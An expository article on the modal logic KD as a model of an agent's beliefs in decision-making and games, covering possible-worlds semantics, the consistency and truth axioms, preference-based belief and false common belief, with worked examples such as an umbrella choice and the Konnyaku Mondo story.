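# The Modal Logic KD as a Model of a Decision-Maker's Beliefs and Criteria of Choice

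## Background: belief operators, possible worlds and games

KD is a formal logic for reasoning about what an agent believes. It is a modal logic because it adds to ordinary propositional logic an operator that applies to whole statements, as "Ann believes that" does in English. The two letters name its axioms. By axiom K, an agent who believes both A and "if A then C" also believes C. By axiom D, no agent believes a contradiction. The agent in this model draws every logical consequence of her beliefs, but she may be wrong about the facts.

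Game theorists use KD to work out what a player can conclude before she chooses. Her best choice usually depends on what the other player does, which she may have to decide without seeing. Hu (2014), in *Prediction/Decision Making in Epistemic Logic*, lists three ways to handle this uncertainty. A player can give up on prediction and use a strategy that is good whatever happens, or a default. She can extrapolate from past play. Or she can infer the other's choice from his preferences and his way of deciding. Tai-Wei Hu and the economist Mamoru Kaneko study this last approach, which requires exact rules of reasoning. Kaneko, in *Undecidability*, sets the analysis in an extension of the two-player version of KD, where a player's reasoning can end in a positive recommendation for a strategy, a negative one, or none.

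### The formal language

The language starts from atomic propositions p, q and so on, which are statements that the logic does not break down further, such as "player 2 chooses L". The connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then) combine them into longer formulas. Each agent i also has a belief operator B_i, and B_i(A) means that agent i believes A. Since A can be any formula, including one that contains belief operators, the language can express beliefs about beliefs.

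| Formula | Reading |
|---|---|
| B_1(p) | Player 1 believes p. |
| ¬B_1(p) | Player 1 does not believe p. |
| B_1(¬p) | Player 1 believes that p is false. |
| ¬B_1(¬p) | Player 1 considers p possible. |
| B_1(p) ∨ B_1(¬p) | Player 1 has an opinion about p, one way or the other. |
| B_1(B_2(p)) | Player 1 believes that player 2 believes p. |
| B_1(p → B_2(p)) | Player 1 believes that if p is true, player 2 believes it. |

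¬B_1(p) does not imply B_1(¬p). Someone who has never thought about p, or who has no evidence either way, believes neither that p is true nor that it is false.

The epistemic depth of a formula is the number of belief operators nested inside one another. van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015) call it modal depth and define it recursively in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*. An atomic proposition has depth 0, negation leaves the depth unchanged, a conjunction has the depth of its deeper part, and each belief operator adds 1. So B_1(q ∧ B_2(p)) has depth 2, while B_1(q) ∧ B_2(p) has depth 1, although both contain the same two operators.

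### Possible worlds

To give these formulas truth values, logicians use models made up of possible worlds. A model has three parts:

- a non-empty set W of worlds, each a way things could be
- an accessibility relation R_i for each agent i, which links a world w to every world that agent i considers possible when w is the actual one
- a valuation V, which fixes the atomic propositions that are true at each world.

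The connectives work at each world as they do in ordinary logic. The clause for belief is:

B_i(A) is true at w if and only if A is true at every world v with w R_i v.

Let p be the proposition "player 2 chooses L", and suppose there are two worlds, w, where p is true, and v, where p is false. At both worlds, player 1 considers only w possible. Player 2 is aware of his own choice, so he considers only w possible at w and only v possible at v.

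Suppose that v is the actual world, so player 2 chooses R. At v, player 1 considers only w possible, and p is true at w, so B_1(p) is true at v. She wrongly believes that he will choose L. The nested formula B_1(B_2(p)) is true at v if B_2(p) is true at w. At w, player 2 considers only w possible, so B_2(p) is true there, and B_1(B_2(p)) is therefore true at v. Player 1 is mistaken about player 2's belief as well as his choice. Player 2 is right about player 1's belief, since B_1(p) is true at v. He considers only v possible at v, so B_2(B_1(p)) is also true there.

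In a second version of the model, the only change is that player 1 considers both worlds possible at each of them. Since p is true at one world and false at the other, neither B_1(p) nor B_1(¬p) is true, so she has no opinion about p. In both versions, each player considers at least one world possible at every world. Logicians call this property seriality, and it corresponds to axiom D.

Under the truth clause, if A and A → C are true at all the worlds an agent considers possible, then C is also true at all of them, so an agent who believes A and A → C also believes C. The textbook *Logic 2* therefore reads the operator as implicit belief, which covers everything that follows from the agent's beliefs, including consequences she has never noticed. People do not believe all the theorems of a theory just because they accept its axioms, so the player in these models is an ideal reasoner.

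### Proof and validity

There are two ways to single out the formulas that hold on logical grounds alone. One goes through proofs. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier ones, and a formula is provable if some proof ends with it. Here is a short proof in KD that a player who believes p ∧ q believes p:

1. (p ∧ q) → p. This is a tautology of propositional logic.
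2. B_1((p ∧ q) → p). This follows from line 1 by necessitation, the rule that every agent believes whatever is provable.
3. B_1((p ∧ q) → p) → (B_1(p ∧ q) → B_1(p)). This is an instance of axiom K.
4. B_1(p ∧ q) → B_1(p). This follows from lines 2 and 3 by modus ponens, the rule that takes "if A then C" and A to C.

KD can also be characterized through models. A formula is valid in a class of models if it is true at every world of every model in the class, and the class for KD consists of the models with serial accessibility relations. Although provability concerns sequences of symbols and validity concerns models, the formulas provable in KD are exactly those valid in this class. Soundness means that every provable formula is valid, and completeness means that every valid formula is provable.

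Soundness lets one show that a formula has no proof without searching through infinitely many proofs, since a single serial model with a world where the formula is false is enough. Consider B_1(p) ∨ B_1(¬p), which means that player 1 has an opinion about p. It is false in the second version of the two-world model, so KD does not prove it. KD does prove two similar-looking formulas: B_1(p) ∨ ¬B_1(p) is a tautology, and B_1(p ∨ ¬p) follows from one by necessitation. Hu uses models in the same way, to show that a player's beliefs do not lead to a decision. For KD, the search for a countermodel is finite in principle because, as van Ditmarsch and colleagues report, any formula of length n that is true somewhere in a serial model is true somewhere in a serial model with at most 2^n worlds.

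Models of knowledge and belief came into economics well before proofs did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), the formal study of knowledge and belief began with work by G.H. von Wright in 1951, and Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) then interpreted the operators in terms of possible worlds. Economists mostly took up a different version, from Robert Aumann's paper *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). Aumann gave each player a partition of the possible states into cells. A player knows an event if it contains every state in the cell where the actual state lies. Since that cell includes the actual state, nobody can know anything false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) also describes a variant for beliefs, which replaces the partitions with serial relations that meet two further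 conditions. The proof-theoretic approach dates from the 1990s, when Kaneko and Nagashima, in *Game Logic and its Applications I* (1996), built a family of logics in which both the players and an outside investigator carry out derivations. They write K_i and read it as "knows", although their axioms allow what a player "knows" to be false; B_i replaces their K_i throughout here. Kaneko (2002), in *Epistemic logics and their game theoretic applications*, introduced economists to both proofs and models and discussed the role of false beliefs in decisions. In slides for a later talk, Kaneko (2013) contrasted treating knowledge as a relation between a player and an event with treating logical inference explicitly. The contrast matters for decision-making because a set of states does not record the steps by which a player could have reached a conclusion.

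### Games

A finite two-person game consists of players 1 and 2, a finite set S_i of strategies for each player i, and a payoff function h_i for each player, which assigns a number to every pair of strategies. Write h_i(s_i; s_j) for player i's payoff when i chooses s_i and the other player, j, chooses s_j. Three definitions recur in everything that follows:

- s_i is a best response to s_j if h_i(s_i; s_j) ≥ h_i(t_i; s_j) for every strategy t_i in S_i.
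- s_i is strictly dominant if h_i(s_i; s_j) > h_i(t_i; s_j) for every other strategy t_i of player i and every strategy s_j of player j.
- A pair (s_1, s_2) is a Nash equilibrium if each strategy in it is a best response to the other.

Randomised choices are left aside here, and without them some games have no Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, so the loser would always rather have shown the other side.

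Economists use the equilibrium concept both to describe a stable state in a recurring situation and to explain how one person makes a single decision in advance. Hu and Kaneko (2026) separate these uses in *Epistemological Bases for Nash and Rationalizability Theories of Prediction/Decision-Making in Games*. Only the second calls for a logic of belief, because a player in a single play cannot observe what others usually do, as she could in a stable state. Hu and Kaneko suppose that she instead predicts the other player's choice by simulating his thinking, then maximises her own payoff against that prediction.

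The following game is the standard example. Player 1 chooses the row, U or D, and player 2 chooses the column, L or R. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff and the second is player 2's.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 2, 3 | 0, 1 |
| **D** | 1, 2 | 3, 0 |

L is strictly dominant for player 2. It gives him 3 rather than 1 against U, and 2 rather than 0 against D, so he doesn't need to predict player 1's choice. Player 1 has no dominant strategy, because U gives her 2 rather than 1 if player 2 chooses L, while D gives her 3 rather than 0 if he chooses R. The only Nash equilibrium is (U, L).

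To infer that she should choose U, player 1 must believe that player 2 prefers L to R whatever she does, and that he acts on his preferences. Her beliefs about him can be false. Suppose she reverses his payoffs and believes that R is his dominant strategy. She then validly infers that she should choose D, expecting a payoff of 3. But player 2 chooses L, so she gets 1, whereas U would have given her 2.

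Other games require more nesting. van Ditmarsch and colleagues work through one in which the players move in turn. The first player can stop at once and take 1, or pass. If she passes, the second player can stop, which gives each of them 2, or pass the move back to her. She then chooses between 4 and 3 for herself, and taking the 4 leaves him with 1. He will stop if he knows that she is rational, because she would take the 4 if he passed. She will pass at the start if she knows that he is rational and that he knows that she is. Her first move therefore depends on knowledge of depth 2, and longer games of the same kind require greater depth.

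### A theory of a game, stated in the logic

The axioms of KD hold for any agent and any subject matter, so the payoffs of a particular game must be added as assumptions. Logicians call such assumptions non-logical axioms, and a set of them a theory. Here the theory consists of the payoffs in the table and a rule for choosing, both stated in KD. Kaneko and Nagashima deliberately separated the logic from the theory so that they could develop the logical framework before applying it to a particular game.

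Hu uses two kinds of atomic formula. The first, Pr_i(s; t), means that player i likes the strategy pair s at least as much as the pair t. In the standard example, the assumptions include Pr_1((U,L); (D,L)) and ¬Pr_1((D,L); (U,L)), because player 1 gets 2 from (U,L) and 1 from (D,L). The statement that U is a best response to L is then also a formula, the conjunction of Pr_1((U,L); (U,L)) and Pr_1((U,L); (D,L)). The second kind, I_i(s_i), means that s_i is a good decision for player i. In KD, I_i(s_i) is just another atomic proposition. Its meaning comes from the decision criterion, the non-logical axiom that relates good decisions to predictions and best responses.

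The payoffs are kept out of the logic because necessitation applies to whatever the logic proves. If Pr_1((U,L); (D,L)) were a logical axiom, then B_2(Pr_1((U,L); (D,L))) would be provable, and so would B_1(B_2(Pr_1((U,L); (D,L)))), and so on. Both players would automatically have correct beliefs about each other's payoffs at every depth, and we could not describe the player 1 who misjudges player 2 and ends up with a payoff of 1. With the payoffs in the theory, each assumption about who believes what has to appear separately.

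Γ_1 denotes the assumptions that player 1 believes about her own and player 2's preferences and decision criteria. For each strategy s_1, Hu asks what follows from player 1's belief in Γ_1. If B_1(I_1(s_1)) is derivable, player 1 has a positive decision on s_1. If B_1(¬I_1(s_1)) is derivable, she has a negative one. If neither is derivable, she reaches no decision, which Hu calls undecidability. An outsider may still be able to establish that neither is derivable.

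In Kaneko and Nagashima's framework, the derivations are primarily those of an outside investigator who reasons about the players' reasoning. In their basic system, if player i is assumed to believe every formula in Γ, the investigator can derive that i believes A exactly when A itself is derivable from Γ. A player can therefore reach the same conclusions from her assumptions as the investigator could reach from them, so if she reaches no decision, the cause is not a lack of logical skill.

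## The system KD and the requirement of consistent belief

KD has three kinds of axiom and two rules. In the table, A and C stand for any formulas and i for any agent.

| | |
|---|---|
| Tautologies | every tautology of propositional logic, including instances such as B_1(q) ∨ ¬B_1(q) |
| Axiom K | B_i(A → C) → (B_i(A) → B_i(C)) |
| Axiom D | ¬B_i(A ∧ ¬A) |
| Modus ponens | from A and A → C, infer C |
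| Necessitation | from A, infer B_i(A) |

The textbook chapter *Completeness and Complexity* calls axiom K the Distribution Axiom, axiom D the Consistency Axiom and necessitation the Knowledge Generalization Rule. Logicians usually name a system after its main axioms and often leave out the K, so KD is also called "D". Removing axiom D from KD leaves the system K.

Necessitation does not apply to assumptions. Let r be "it is raining". If an analyst could assume r, infer B_1(r) by necessitation and then conclude r → B_1(r), every agent would believe every truth. In propositional logic, the deduction theorem says that a derivation of C from the assumption A always yields a proof of A → C. *Completeness and Complexity* shows that this theorem fails for K if necessitation can be applied to assumptions, and it fails for KD for the same reason. Deriving C from an assumption A about a particular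 game therefore means proving A → C.

### Three ways to write axiom D

Authors write axiom D in three ways (the subscript i is left out where only one agent matters):

- ¬B(A ∧ ¬A): she does not believe a contradiction.
- ¬(B(A) ∧ B(¬A)): she does not believe both a statement and its negation.
- B(A) → ¬B(¬A): if she believes a statement, she considers it possible.

Kaneko and Nagashima use ¬B(A ∧ ¬A) and call it a "minimum requirement": no contradiction should follow from what a player basically knows.

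The formulas ¬(B(A) ∧ B(¬A)) and B(A) → ¬B(¬A) are equivalent by propositional logic alone. Getting to them from ¬B(A ∧ ¬A) takes K and necessitation:

1. A → (¬A → (A ∧ ¬A)). This is a tautology.
2. B(A → (¬A → (A ∧ ¬A))). This follows from line 1 by necessitation.
3. B(A) → B(¬A → (A ∧ ¬A)). This follows from line 2 by K.
4. B(A) → (B(¬A) → B(A ∧ ¬A)). This follows from line 3 by K again.
5. ¬B(A ∧ ¬A). This is axiom D.
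6. ¬(B(A) ∧ B(¬A)). This follows from lines 4 and 5.

The proof of the converse does not use K. Since ¬(A ∧ ¬A) is a tautology, she believes it by necessitation. If she never believes both a statement and its negation, she cannot also believe A ∧ ¬A.

Without K, the six-line proof fails, and a small model shows that no other proof is possible. The model has two worlds, w and v, with p true only at w. Instead of an accessibility relation, it has a list of sets of worlds, which at both worlds is {w}, {v} and {w, v}. She believes a formula exactly when the set of worlds where it is true is on the list. She therefore believes p, since {w} is on the list, and ¬p, since {v} is. She believes every tautology too. Since A ∧ ¬A is true at no world and the empty set is not on the list, ¬B(A ∧ ¬A) holds for every A, but ¬(B(p) ∧ B(¬p)) is false.

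K fails in this model. The decision-maker believes p and also believes ¬p, which is equivalent to p → (p ∧ ¬p), but she does not believe p ∧ ¬p. She resembles someone who holds two opinions on different occasions and never puts them together. The lottery paradox also depends on the difference between believing several statements and believing their conjunction.

### Seriality and completeness

A frame is a model without its valuation, so it consists of a set of worlds and an accessibility relation for each agent. A formula is valid on a frame if it is true at every world under every valuation. Axiom D is valid on a frame if and only if the frame is serial.

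If the frame is serial, then at any world w the agent considers some world v possible. Since A ∧ ¬A is false at v, it is not true at every world she considers possible at w. So B(A ∧ ¬A) is false at w, and D is true at w.

Now suppose the frame is not serial. Then at some world w she considers no world possible. B(A ∧ ¬A) is true at w if A ∧ ¬A is true at every world she considers possible there. Since there are no such worlds, this condition holds vacuously, so B(A ∧ ¬A) is true at w and D is false at w.

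Seriality has to hold at every world, including worlds that only another player considers possible. Correspondingly, since ¬B_1(A ∧ ¬A) is an axiom, necessitation gives B_2(¬B_1(A ∧ ¬A)), then B_1(B_2(¬B_1(A ∧ ¬A))), and so on. In KD, players are consistent, believe each other to be consistent, and believe that the others believe it. KD therefore cannot represent a player 1 who considers it possible that player 2's beliefs are inconsistent. Kaneko and Nagashima's basic system, by contrast, makes each player consistent but does not make the players believe this of one another.

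Soundness follows from the first half of the proof, since the other axioms are true in all models and the rules preserve validity. Completeness requires that every formula unprovable in KD be false in some serial model. *Completeness and Complexity* proves the corresponding result for K with a single large model, the canonical model, and the axiom D requires only one more step.

A set of formulas is consistent if KD does not refute the conjunction of any finite number of its members. A consistent set is maximal if adding any further formula would make it inconsistent. Every consistent set can be extended to a maximal one by going through all the formulas of the language in order and adding each one that keeps the set consistent. A maximal set contains every theorem of KD and, for each formula A, exactly one of A and ¬A.

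The worlds of the canonical model are the maximal consistent sets. An atomic proposition is true at a world if the world contains it. Agent i considers world W possible at world V if W contains every formula A for which B_i(A) is in V. It follows by induction on the length of formulas that a formula is true at a world exactly when the world contains it.

The hard case in the induction is belief. Suppose B_i(A) is not in V. We then need to show that agent i considers some world possible at V where A is false. Such a world exists if ¬A is consistent with everything i believes at V. If it were not, KD would prove A from finitely many of those beliefs, C_1 to C_k. By necessitation and K, B_i(A) would then follow from B_i(C_1), ..., B_i(C_k), so it would be in V, contrary to our assumption.

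The step for D shows that this model is serial. Agent i considers some world possible at V if the set of formulas she believes there is consistent, since any consistent set extends to a maximal consistent set. If the set were inconsistent, KD would prove a contradiction from finitely many of its formulas, and by the same use of necessitation and K, B_i(p ∧ ¬p) would be in V. But V is consistent and contains ¬B_i(p ∧ ¬p), an instance of D, so it cannot also contain B_i(p ∧ ¬p).

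Finally, if KD does not prove A, then ¬A is consistent and belongs to some maximal set. At that world, A is false.

### An umbrella decision

Suppose Ann is leaving the house and can take her umbrella or leave it at home. Her payoffs depend on the weather:

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| **Take** | 2 | 1 |
| **Leave** | 0 | 3 |

Ann believes that taking the umbrella pays more if this is true at every world she considers possible. There are four cases.

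| Weather in the worlds Ann considers possible | Believes that taking pays more | Believes that leaving pays more |
|---|---|---|
| Rain only | yes | no |
| Dry only | no | yes |
| Some of each | no | no |
| No worlds at all | yes | yes |

In the first two cases, her beliefs are enough to determine her choice. When she considers both kinds of weather possible, she needs something more, such as a probability q of rain. Taking the umbrella then has an expected payoff of 2q + (1 − q), and leaving it has an expected payoff of 3(1 − q), so she should take it if q is greater than 1/2.

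When she considers no worlds possible, she believes both that taking is better than leaving and that leaving is better than taking. Inconsistent beliefs about the weather lead to the same result. Suppose she trusts a forecast of rain and also a neighbour who says it will stay dry. She believes that taking is better if it rains and that leaving is better if it does not, so by K she believes both conclusions.

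The problem also affects options that nobody would consider. Suppose Ann could also buy a second umbrella on the way, with a payoff of 1 if it rains and 0 if it is dry. This is worse than taking the old one in any weather, yet Ann also believes that it pays more, because she believes every formula. A different criterion does not help. Ann considers no world possible, so she has no payoffs to compare if she judges each act by its worst payoff over the worlds she considers possible. She also cannot assign probabilities that sum to 1 over an empty set of worlds.

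In Hu's terms, a player with such beliefs has both a positive and a negative decision on every strategy, since B_1(I_1(s_1)) and B_1(¬I_1(s_1)) are both true. Axiom D prevents her from having both decisions on the same strategy, though she may still have neither, as the case of mixed weather shows.

### Belief derived from preferences

In the umbrella example, Ann's choice follows from her beliefs. Morris (1996), in *The logic of belief and belief change*, instead deduced the logical properties of belief from an agent's preferences. This extended the approach of Leonard Savage, who had shown in 1954 how to deduce an agent's probabilities from consistency axioms on her preferences.

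Schipper (2013), in *Preference-Based Unawareness*, describes the construction. There is a finite set of states, and an act assigns a money prize to each state. At every state, the agent has a complete and transitive preference ranking over all acts. An event (a set of states) is null for her if she is indifferent between any two acts that differ only in what they pay on that event. She believes an event if its complement is null.

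For example, suppose Ann would pay nothing for a ticket that pays €1,000 if it rains, and that no other change to what she gets in the rain matters to her. Rain is then null for her, and in Morris's sense she believes that it will stay dry. The definition also yields an accessibility relation, in which she considers a state possible if she is not indifferent between some two acts that differ only at that state.

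Each part of KD now rests on a property of her preferences:

- Necessitation needs reflexivity, meaning that she is indifferent between an act and itself. The complement of the set of all states is empty, and two acts that differ only on the empty set are the same act.
- K needs transitive indifference. Suppose she believes E and believes F, and two acts differ only outside the overlap of E and F. Change one act into the other in two steps, first outside E and then in the remaining states outside F. She is indifferent at each step, so she is indifferent between the two acts, and she believes that E and F both hold.
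- D needs non-triviality, the condition that at every state she strictly prefers some act to some other act.

Asheim (2000), in *Deriving Belief Operators from Preferences*, uses non-triviality to show that at least one state is not null. If every state were null, any act x could be turned into any other act y by replacing its prizes one state at a time, and the decision-maker would be indifferent at every step. She would then be indifferent between all acts, so her preferences would be trivial. If her preferences are non-trivial, she therefore considers at least one state possible, which is seriality. For complete preferences the converse also holds, because a state that is not null gives her a strict preference between two acts. Asheim and Søvik (2003), in *The semantics of preference-based belief operators*, also derive a serial relation from non-triviality, without requiring that she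 can rank every pair of acts. Savage had a similar condition, which according to *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals* (2013) was meant to avoid the trivial case in which all consequences are equally good.

These properties do not guarantee that her beliefs are true, since the actual state may be null. Schipper credits Morris with the condition that would add the truth axiom, namely that no state is null when it is the actual state.

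The agent with trivial preferences is indifferent between the two acts, whereas the Ann who considers no worlds possible believes that each is better than the other. A second definition, which Asheim takes from a 1997 chapter by Morris, is closer to the umbrella argument. An agent strongly believes a non-empty event E if she strictly prefers x to y whenever x has a higher payoff than y at every state in E. If Ann strongly believed both that it will rain and that it will stay dry, she would have to strictly prefer taking the umbrella to leaving it, and also leaving it to taking it. Strict preference is asymmetric, so she cannot strongly believe both.

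Strong belief can violate K, however, when preferences are incomplete and payoffs have an upper or lower limit. Asheim gives an example with three states in which an agent strongly believes {1, 2} and strongly believes {1, 3}, but does not strongly believe {1}. If she strongly believed {1}, she would prefer the act with payoffs (1, 0, 0) to the act with payoffs (0, 1, 1). With unlimited payoffs, her other two beliefs would lead her to this preference through an intermediate act such as (0.5, 5, −1), which is worse than (1, 0, 0) at states 1 and 3 and better than (0, 1, 1) at states 1 and 2. If payoffs must lie between 0 and 1, no such act is available. Asheim points out that payoffs are limited in any game with finitely many outcomes, and proposes another definition of belief that satisfies K and D in that case too.

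The definitions can also give different results when preferences are complete. Morris (1994), in *Alternative Notions of Knowledge*, considers an agent with a sequence of probability distributions, who uses the later ones only to break ties. Suppose Ann's first distribution gives dry weather probability 1 and her second gives rain probability 1. She leaves her umbrella at home, because the first distribution decides. But if two tickets pay the same when it is dry, she picks the one that pays more when it rains. Rain is therefore not null for her, so she strongly believes in dry weather but does not believe in it by the definition based on null events. *Cautious Belief and Iterated Admissibility* (2023) still uses this stricter definition, under the name "certain belief", and characterises null events as those with probability zero in every distribution of the sequence.

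A more basic problem with deriving belief from preference is that an event can be null because the agent does not care what happens if it occurs. *On rereading Savage* (2021) gives the example of someone who has no interest in what becomes of his wealth after his death. All life-threatening events are null for him, so by Morris's definition he believes that they will not happen. Stating the payoffs in utility instead of money, as Asheim does, does not solve this problem, since one would still have to find a prize that he cares about in those states. The same ambiguity affects D. A person who is indifferent between all acts has trivial preferences, but her beliefs may be consistent and she may lack only desires.

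Schipper offers another reading of preferences that seem to violate D. In his models, an agent for whom both rain and dry weather are null is unaware of the question, meaning that she has no concept of it. This works because his models contain several sets of states, some described in a poorer vocabulary than others, and she still considers states in a poorer set possible. He also doubts that definitions based on preferences are behavioural in practice, because it is hard to see how anyone would set up a bet on what a person believes about her own beliefs. He suggests treating the preferences as what a modeller or another player expects her to choose.

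### The case against D

People do hold inconsistent beliefs. Ann may believe that she has a dentist's appointment at three on Thursday and also that she is free all Thursday afternoon, because she has never thought of the two together. Other inconsistencies are much harder to find. In 1902, Bertrand Russell wrote to Gottlob Frege that a contradiction followed from the axioms on which Frege had based arithmetic. KD cannot describe Ann's beliefs or Frege's. An agent in KD believes everything that follows from her beliefs, so D excludes hidden contradictions as well as obvious ones.

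Dropping D and keeping K would not make the model more realistic. Any formula follows from A and ¬A, so an agent who satisfies K and believes both A and ¬A believes everything, including that every option is the best. Frege had inconsistent beliefs but did not believe everything, and Ann can still decide about the umbrella despite her confusion about Thursday. To describe them, we would have to weaken K, as in the model where an agent believes p and ¬p but not their conjunction.

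A player needs K to decide. In the standard example, player 1 could not predict player 2's choice without combining her beliefs about his payoffs with her belief that he acts on them. The best defence of D is that an agent who combines her beliefs can use them to choose only if they are consistent. D describes an idealised agent whose beliefs can guide a choice, and it does not imply that people are generally consistent.

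The defence works best if B covers only the beliefs that the agent brings to one decision. Ann's beliefs about the weather can then satisfy KD even though her beliefs about Thursday do not. If a friend invites her to tea at three on Thursday, her two conflicting beliefs about that afternoon both become relevant, and she has to give one up before she can answer. KD has no rule for choosing which one to give up.

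## Belief without the truth axiom

Axiom D makes an agent's beliefs consistent with one another, but consistent beliefs can still be false. To exclude false beliefs, logicians add the truth axiom T:

B_i(A) → A

T is valid on a frame if and only if the accessibility relation is reflexive, which means that at every world the agent considers that world possible. If the relation is reflexive and B_i(A) is true at w, then A is true at every world she considers possible at w, including w itself. If the relation is not reflexive, there is some world w at which she does not consider w possible. Let p be false at w and true everywhere else. Then at w she believes p although p is false, so T fails.

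T implies D. One instance of T is B_i(A ∧ ¬A) → (A ∧ ¬A), and since A ∧ ¬A is never true, ¬B_i(A ∧ ¬A) follows. Similarly, every reflexive frame is serial, because an agent who considers the actual world possible considers at least one world possible.

D does not imply T. In the earlier two-world model, p ("player 2 chooses L") is true at w and false at v, and at both worlds player 1 considers only w possible. The model is serial, but at v she wrongly believes p, so KD does not prove B_1(p) → p.

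In *Logics of False Belief and Radical Ignorance*, Fan (2024) studies false belief as a notion in its own right. An agent is wrong about A if she believes A and A is false. If she also believes C, she is wrong about A ∧ C, because she believes the conjunction and it is false whenever A is false. Suppose Ann wrongly believes that it will stay dry and rightly believes that it is Thursday. Then she also wrongly believes that it is Thursday and will stay dry.

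### Believing that one's beliefs are true

Neither B(A) → A nor B(B(A) → A) is a theorem of KD. The first formula means that if the agent believes A, then A is true, and the second means that she believes this about herself.

For a countermodel to the second formula, let p be true at w and false at v. The agent considers only v possible at w, and only w possible at v. She therefore believes ¬p at w. She also believes at w that she believes p, because B(p) is true at v. So at w she believes that she is wrong about p, and B(B(p) → p) is false there.

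This agent does not in fact believe p, so she is mistaken about her own beliefs. The same is true of any agent in KD who believes that she is wrong about some A, because she believes ¬A and by D cannot also believe A.

The second formula becomes provable in KD45, which adds the introspection axioms 4 (if she believes A, she believes that she believes it) and 5 (if she does not believe A, she believes that she does not). There are two cases:

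- She believes A. Since A → (B(A) → A) is a tautology, she also believes B(A) → A.
- She does not believe A. By axiom 5 she believes ¬B(A), and B(A) → A follows from ¬B(A).

This proof does not use axiom 4 or D. An agent in KD45 therefore believes each of her beliefs to be true, even when it is false. Axioms 4 and 5 also hold in the model where, at both worlds, she considers only w possible. At v she falsely believes p and believes that she is right about p, and she could not discover the error by examining her own beliefs.

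### A good decision based on a false belief

In the standard example, player 2's dominant strategy is L, and the best response to it is U. Suppose player 1 believes this, but player 2's real payoffs are different:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 2, 1 | 0, 3 |
| **D** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Now R is dominant for Player 2. Player 1 expects him to choose L, so she chooses U. He chooses R, and she gets 0 instead of the 3 she would have got from D.

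Let w be a world where player 2 chooses L and the payoffs are the ones player 1 believes in. Let v be the actual world, where player 2 chooses R and the payoffs are the ones in the table. Player 1 considers only w possible at both worlds. Let G be the statement "U gives player 1 more than D", which is true at w and false at v. B_1(G) is therefore true at v even though G is false there. Her choice of U was rational, because she did what she believed would give her more, but it was a bad choice given the facts. She would have got 3 by choosing D, but she would have been acting against her own beliefs.

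With T, these two judgments could not conflict, because B_1(G) implies G. But T only requires player 1 to consider v possible at v, which does not give her the information she lacks. If she still considers w possible too, she no longer expects L and has no belief about whether U or D gives her a higher payoff, so her beliefs lead to no decision instead of a mistaken one.

### What T implies about other players

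For a single agent, T concerns only the relation between her beliefs and the facts. With two players it also restricts what each can believe about the other:

1. B_2(A) → A. This is axiom T for player 2.
2. B_1(B_2(A) → A). This follows from line 1 by necessitation.
3. B_1(B_2(A)) → B_1(A). This follows from line 2 by K.

So player 1 must share every belief she attributes to player 2. This makes bluffing impossible to describe. A poker player with a weak hand may believe that her opponent thinks it is strong, but by line 3 she would then have to believe it is strong herself.

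Line 3 depends on necessitation, which makes each player believe that the others' beliefs are true, believe that the others believe this, and so on. Bonanno and Nehring, in *Varieties of Interpersonal Compatibility of Beliefs*, conclude that T amounts to assuming common knowledge that everyone's beliefs are correct.

Some weaker conditions also turn out to be strong. One is that no two players have opposite beliefs, so that if i believes A, then j does not believe ¬A. Together with axiom 5, this implies that every player is right whenever she believes that another player believes something. If j does not believe A, then by axiom 5 j believes that she does not believe A. Since i cannot have the opposite belief, i does not believe that j believes A.

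### False common belief

A statement is common belief if every player believes it, every player believes that every player believes it, and so on without end. We write B_*(A) for "A is common belief". In a model, B_*(A) is true at w if A is true at every world reachable from w in one or more steps, where each step goes from a world to one that some player considers possible there. Common knowledge has the same definition, but with operators that satisfy T. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* explains that common belief results from weakening the assumptions in David Lewis's account of common knowledge.

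With T, every world can be reached from itself, so whatever is common knowledge is true. Without T, common belief can be false. Suppose two friends have arranged to meet at a café, and it is common belief between them that the café is open. Each correctly predicts that the other will go, so both go, but the café is closed.

People can also hold false beliefs about each other. Hu and Kaneko (2013), in *Interactive incompleteness for prediction/decision making in games*, illustrate such a misunderstanding with a Japanese comic story, *Konnyaku Mondo*. Rokubei, who makes a jelly called konnyaku, moves into the abandoned temple next door and pretends to be a monk. A travelling Zen monk challenges him to a debate on Buddhism. Rokubei knows nothing about Buddhism, so he stays silent. The monk tries to communicate with him in many ways, and after some time Rokubei starts to respond with gestures.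 The monk takes these for a style of debate and answers with gestures of his own. Eventually the monk declares that Rokubei's thoughts are far more profound than his own, and leaves. A neighbour who watched the whole debate asks each of them what happened. The monk says he is not trained well enough to compete with such a master. Rokubei says the man was a beggar who insulted his jelly, and that he taught him a lesson.

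Hu and Kaneko point out that the two men have correct common knowledge of the gestures and of Rokubei's victory, but that their interpretations differ and are incorrect. A model with three worlds makes this precise:

- At m, the gestures were a debate about Buddhism, and both men consider only m possible.
- At r, the gestures were a quarrel about jelly, and both men consider only r possible.
- At a, the actual world, the monk considers only m possible and Rokubei considers only r possible.

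The gestures and the winner are the same at all three worlds, so they are common belief at a, and the belief is true. It is not common belief that the gestures were about Buddhism, because this is false at r, but the monk believes that it is common belief. Rokubei makes the corresponding mistake about the jelly. The two men also have a false common belief at a, that they understood the gestures in the same way. This is true at m and r, the only worlds reachable from a, but false at a.

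The same can happen in a game:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 2, 3 | 0, 1 |
| **D** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Neither player has a dominant strategy. Player 1 wrongly believes that L is dominant for player 2, so she chooses U. Player 2 wrongly believes that U is dominant for player 1, so he chooses L. They get 2 and 3, as they expected, and neither can tell from the result that the other had different reasons from the ones they assumed. Correct beliefs about the payoffs would have made the decision harder, because the game has two equilibria, (U, L) and (D, R), and neither player could have used dominance to predict the other's choice.

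Mistakes about what is commonly believed also give common belief a different logic from common knowledge. Bonanno and Nehring (1998), in *Intersubjective Consistency of Knowledge and Belief*, describe a philosopher who knows that his name is spelled "Rabinowicz". A second person thinks that it is spelled "Rabinowizc" and that this spelling is common belief between them. The wrong spelling is not common belief, because the philosopher does not believe it. This fact is not itself commonly believed, because the second person thinks the wrong spelling is common belief. Common belief can therefore violate the counterpart of axiom 5 even when each person's own beliefs satisfy KD45. Common knowledge satisfies it when each person's knowledge satisfies T and axiom 5.

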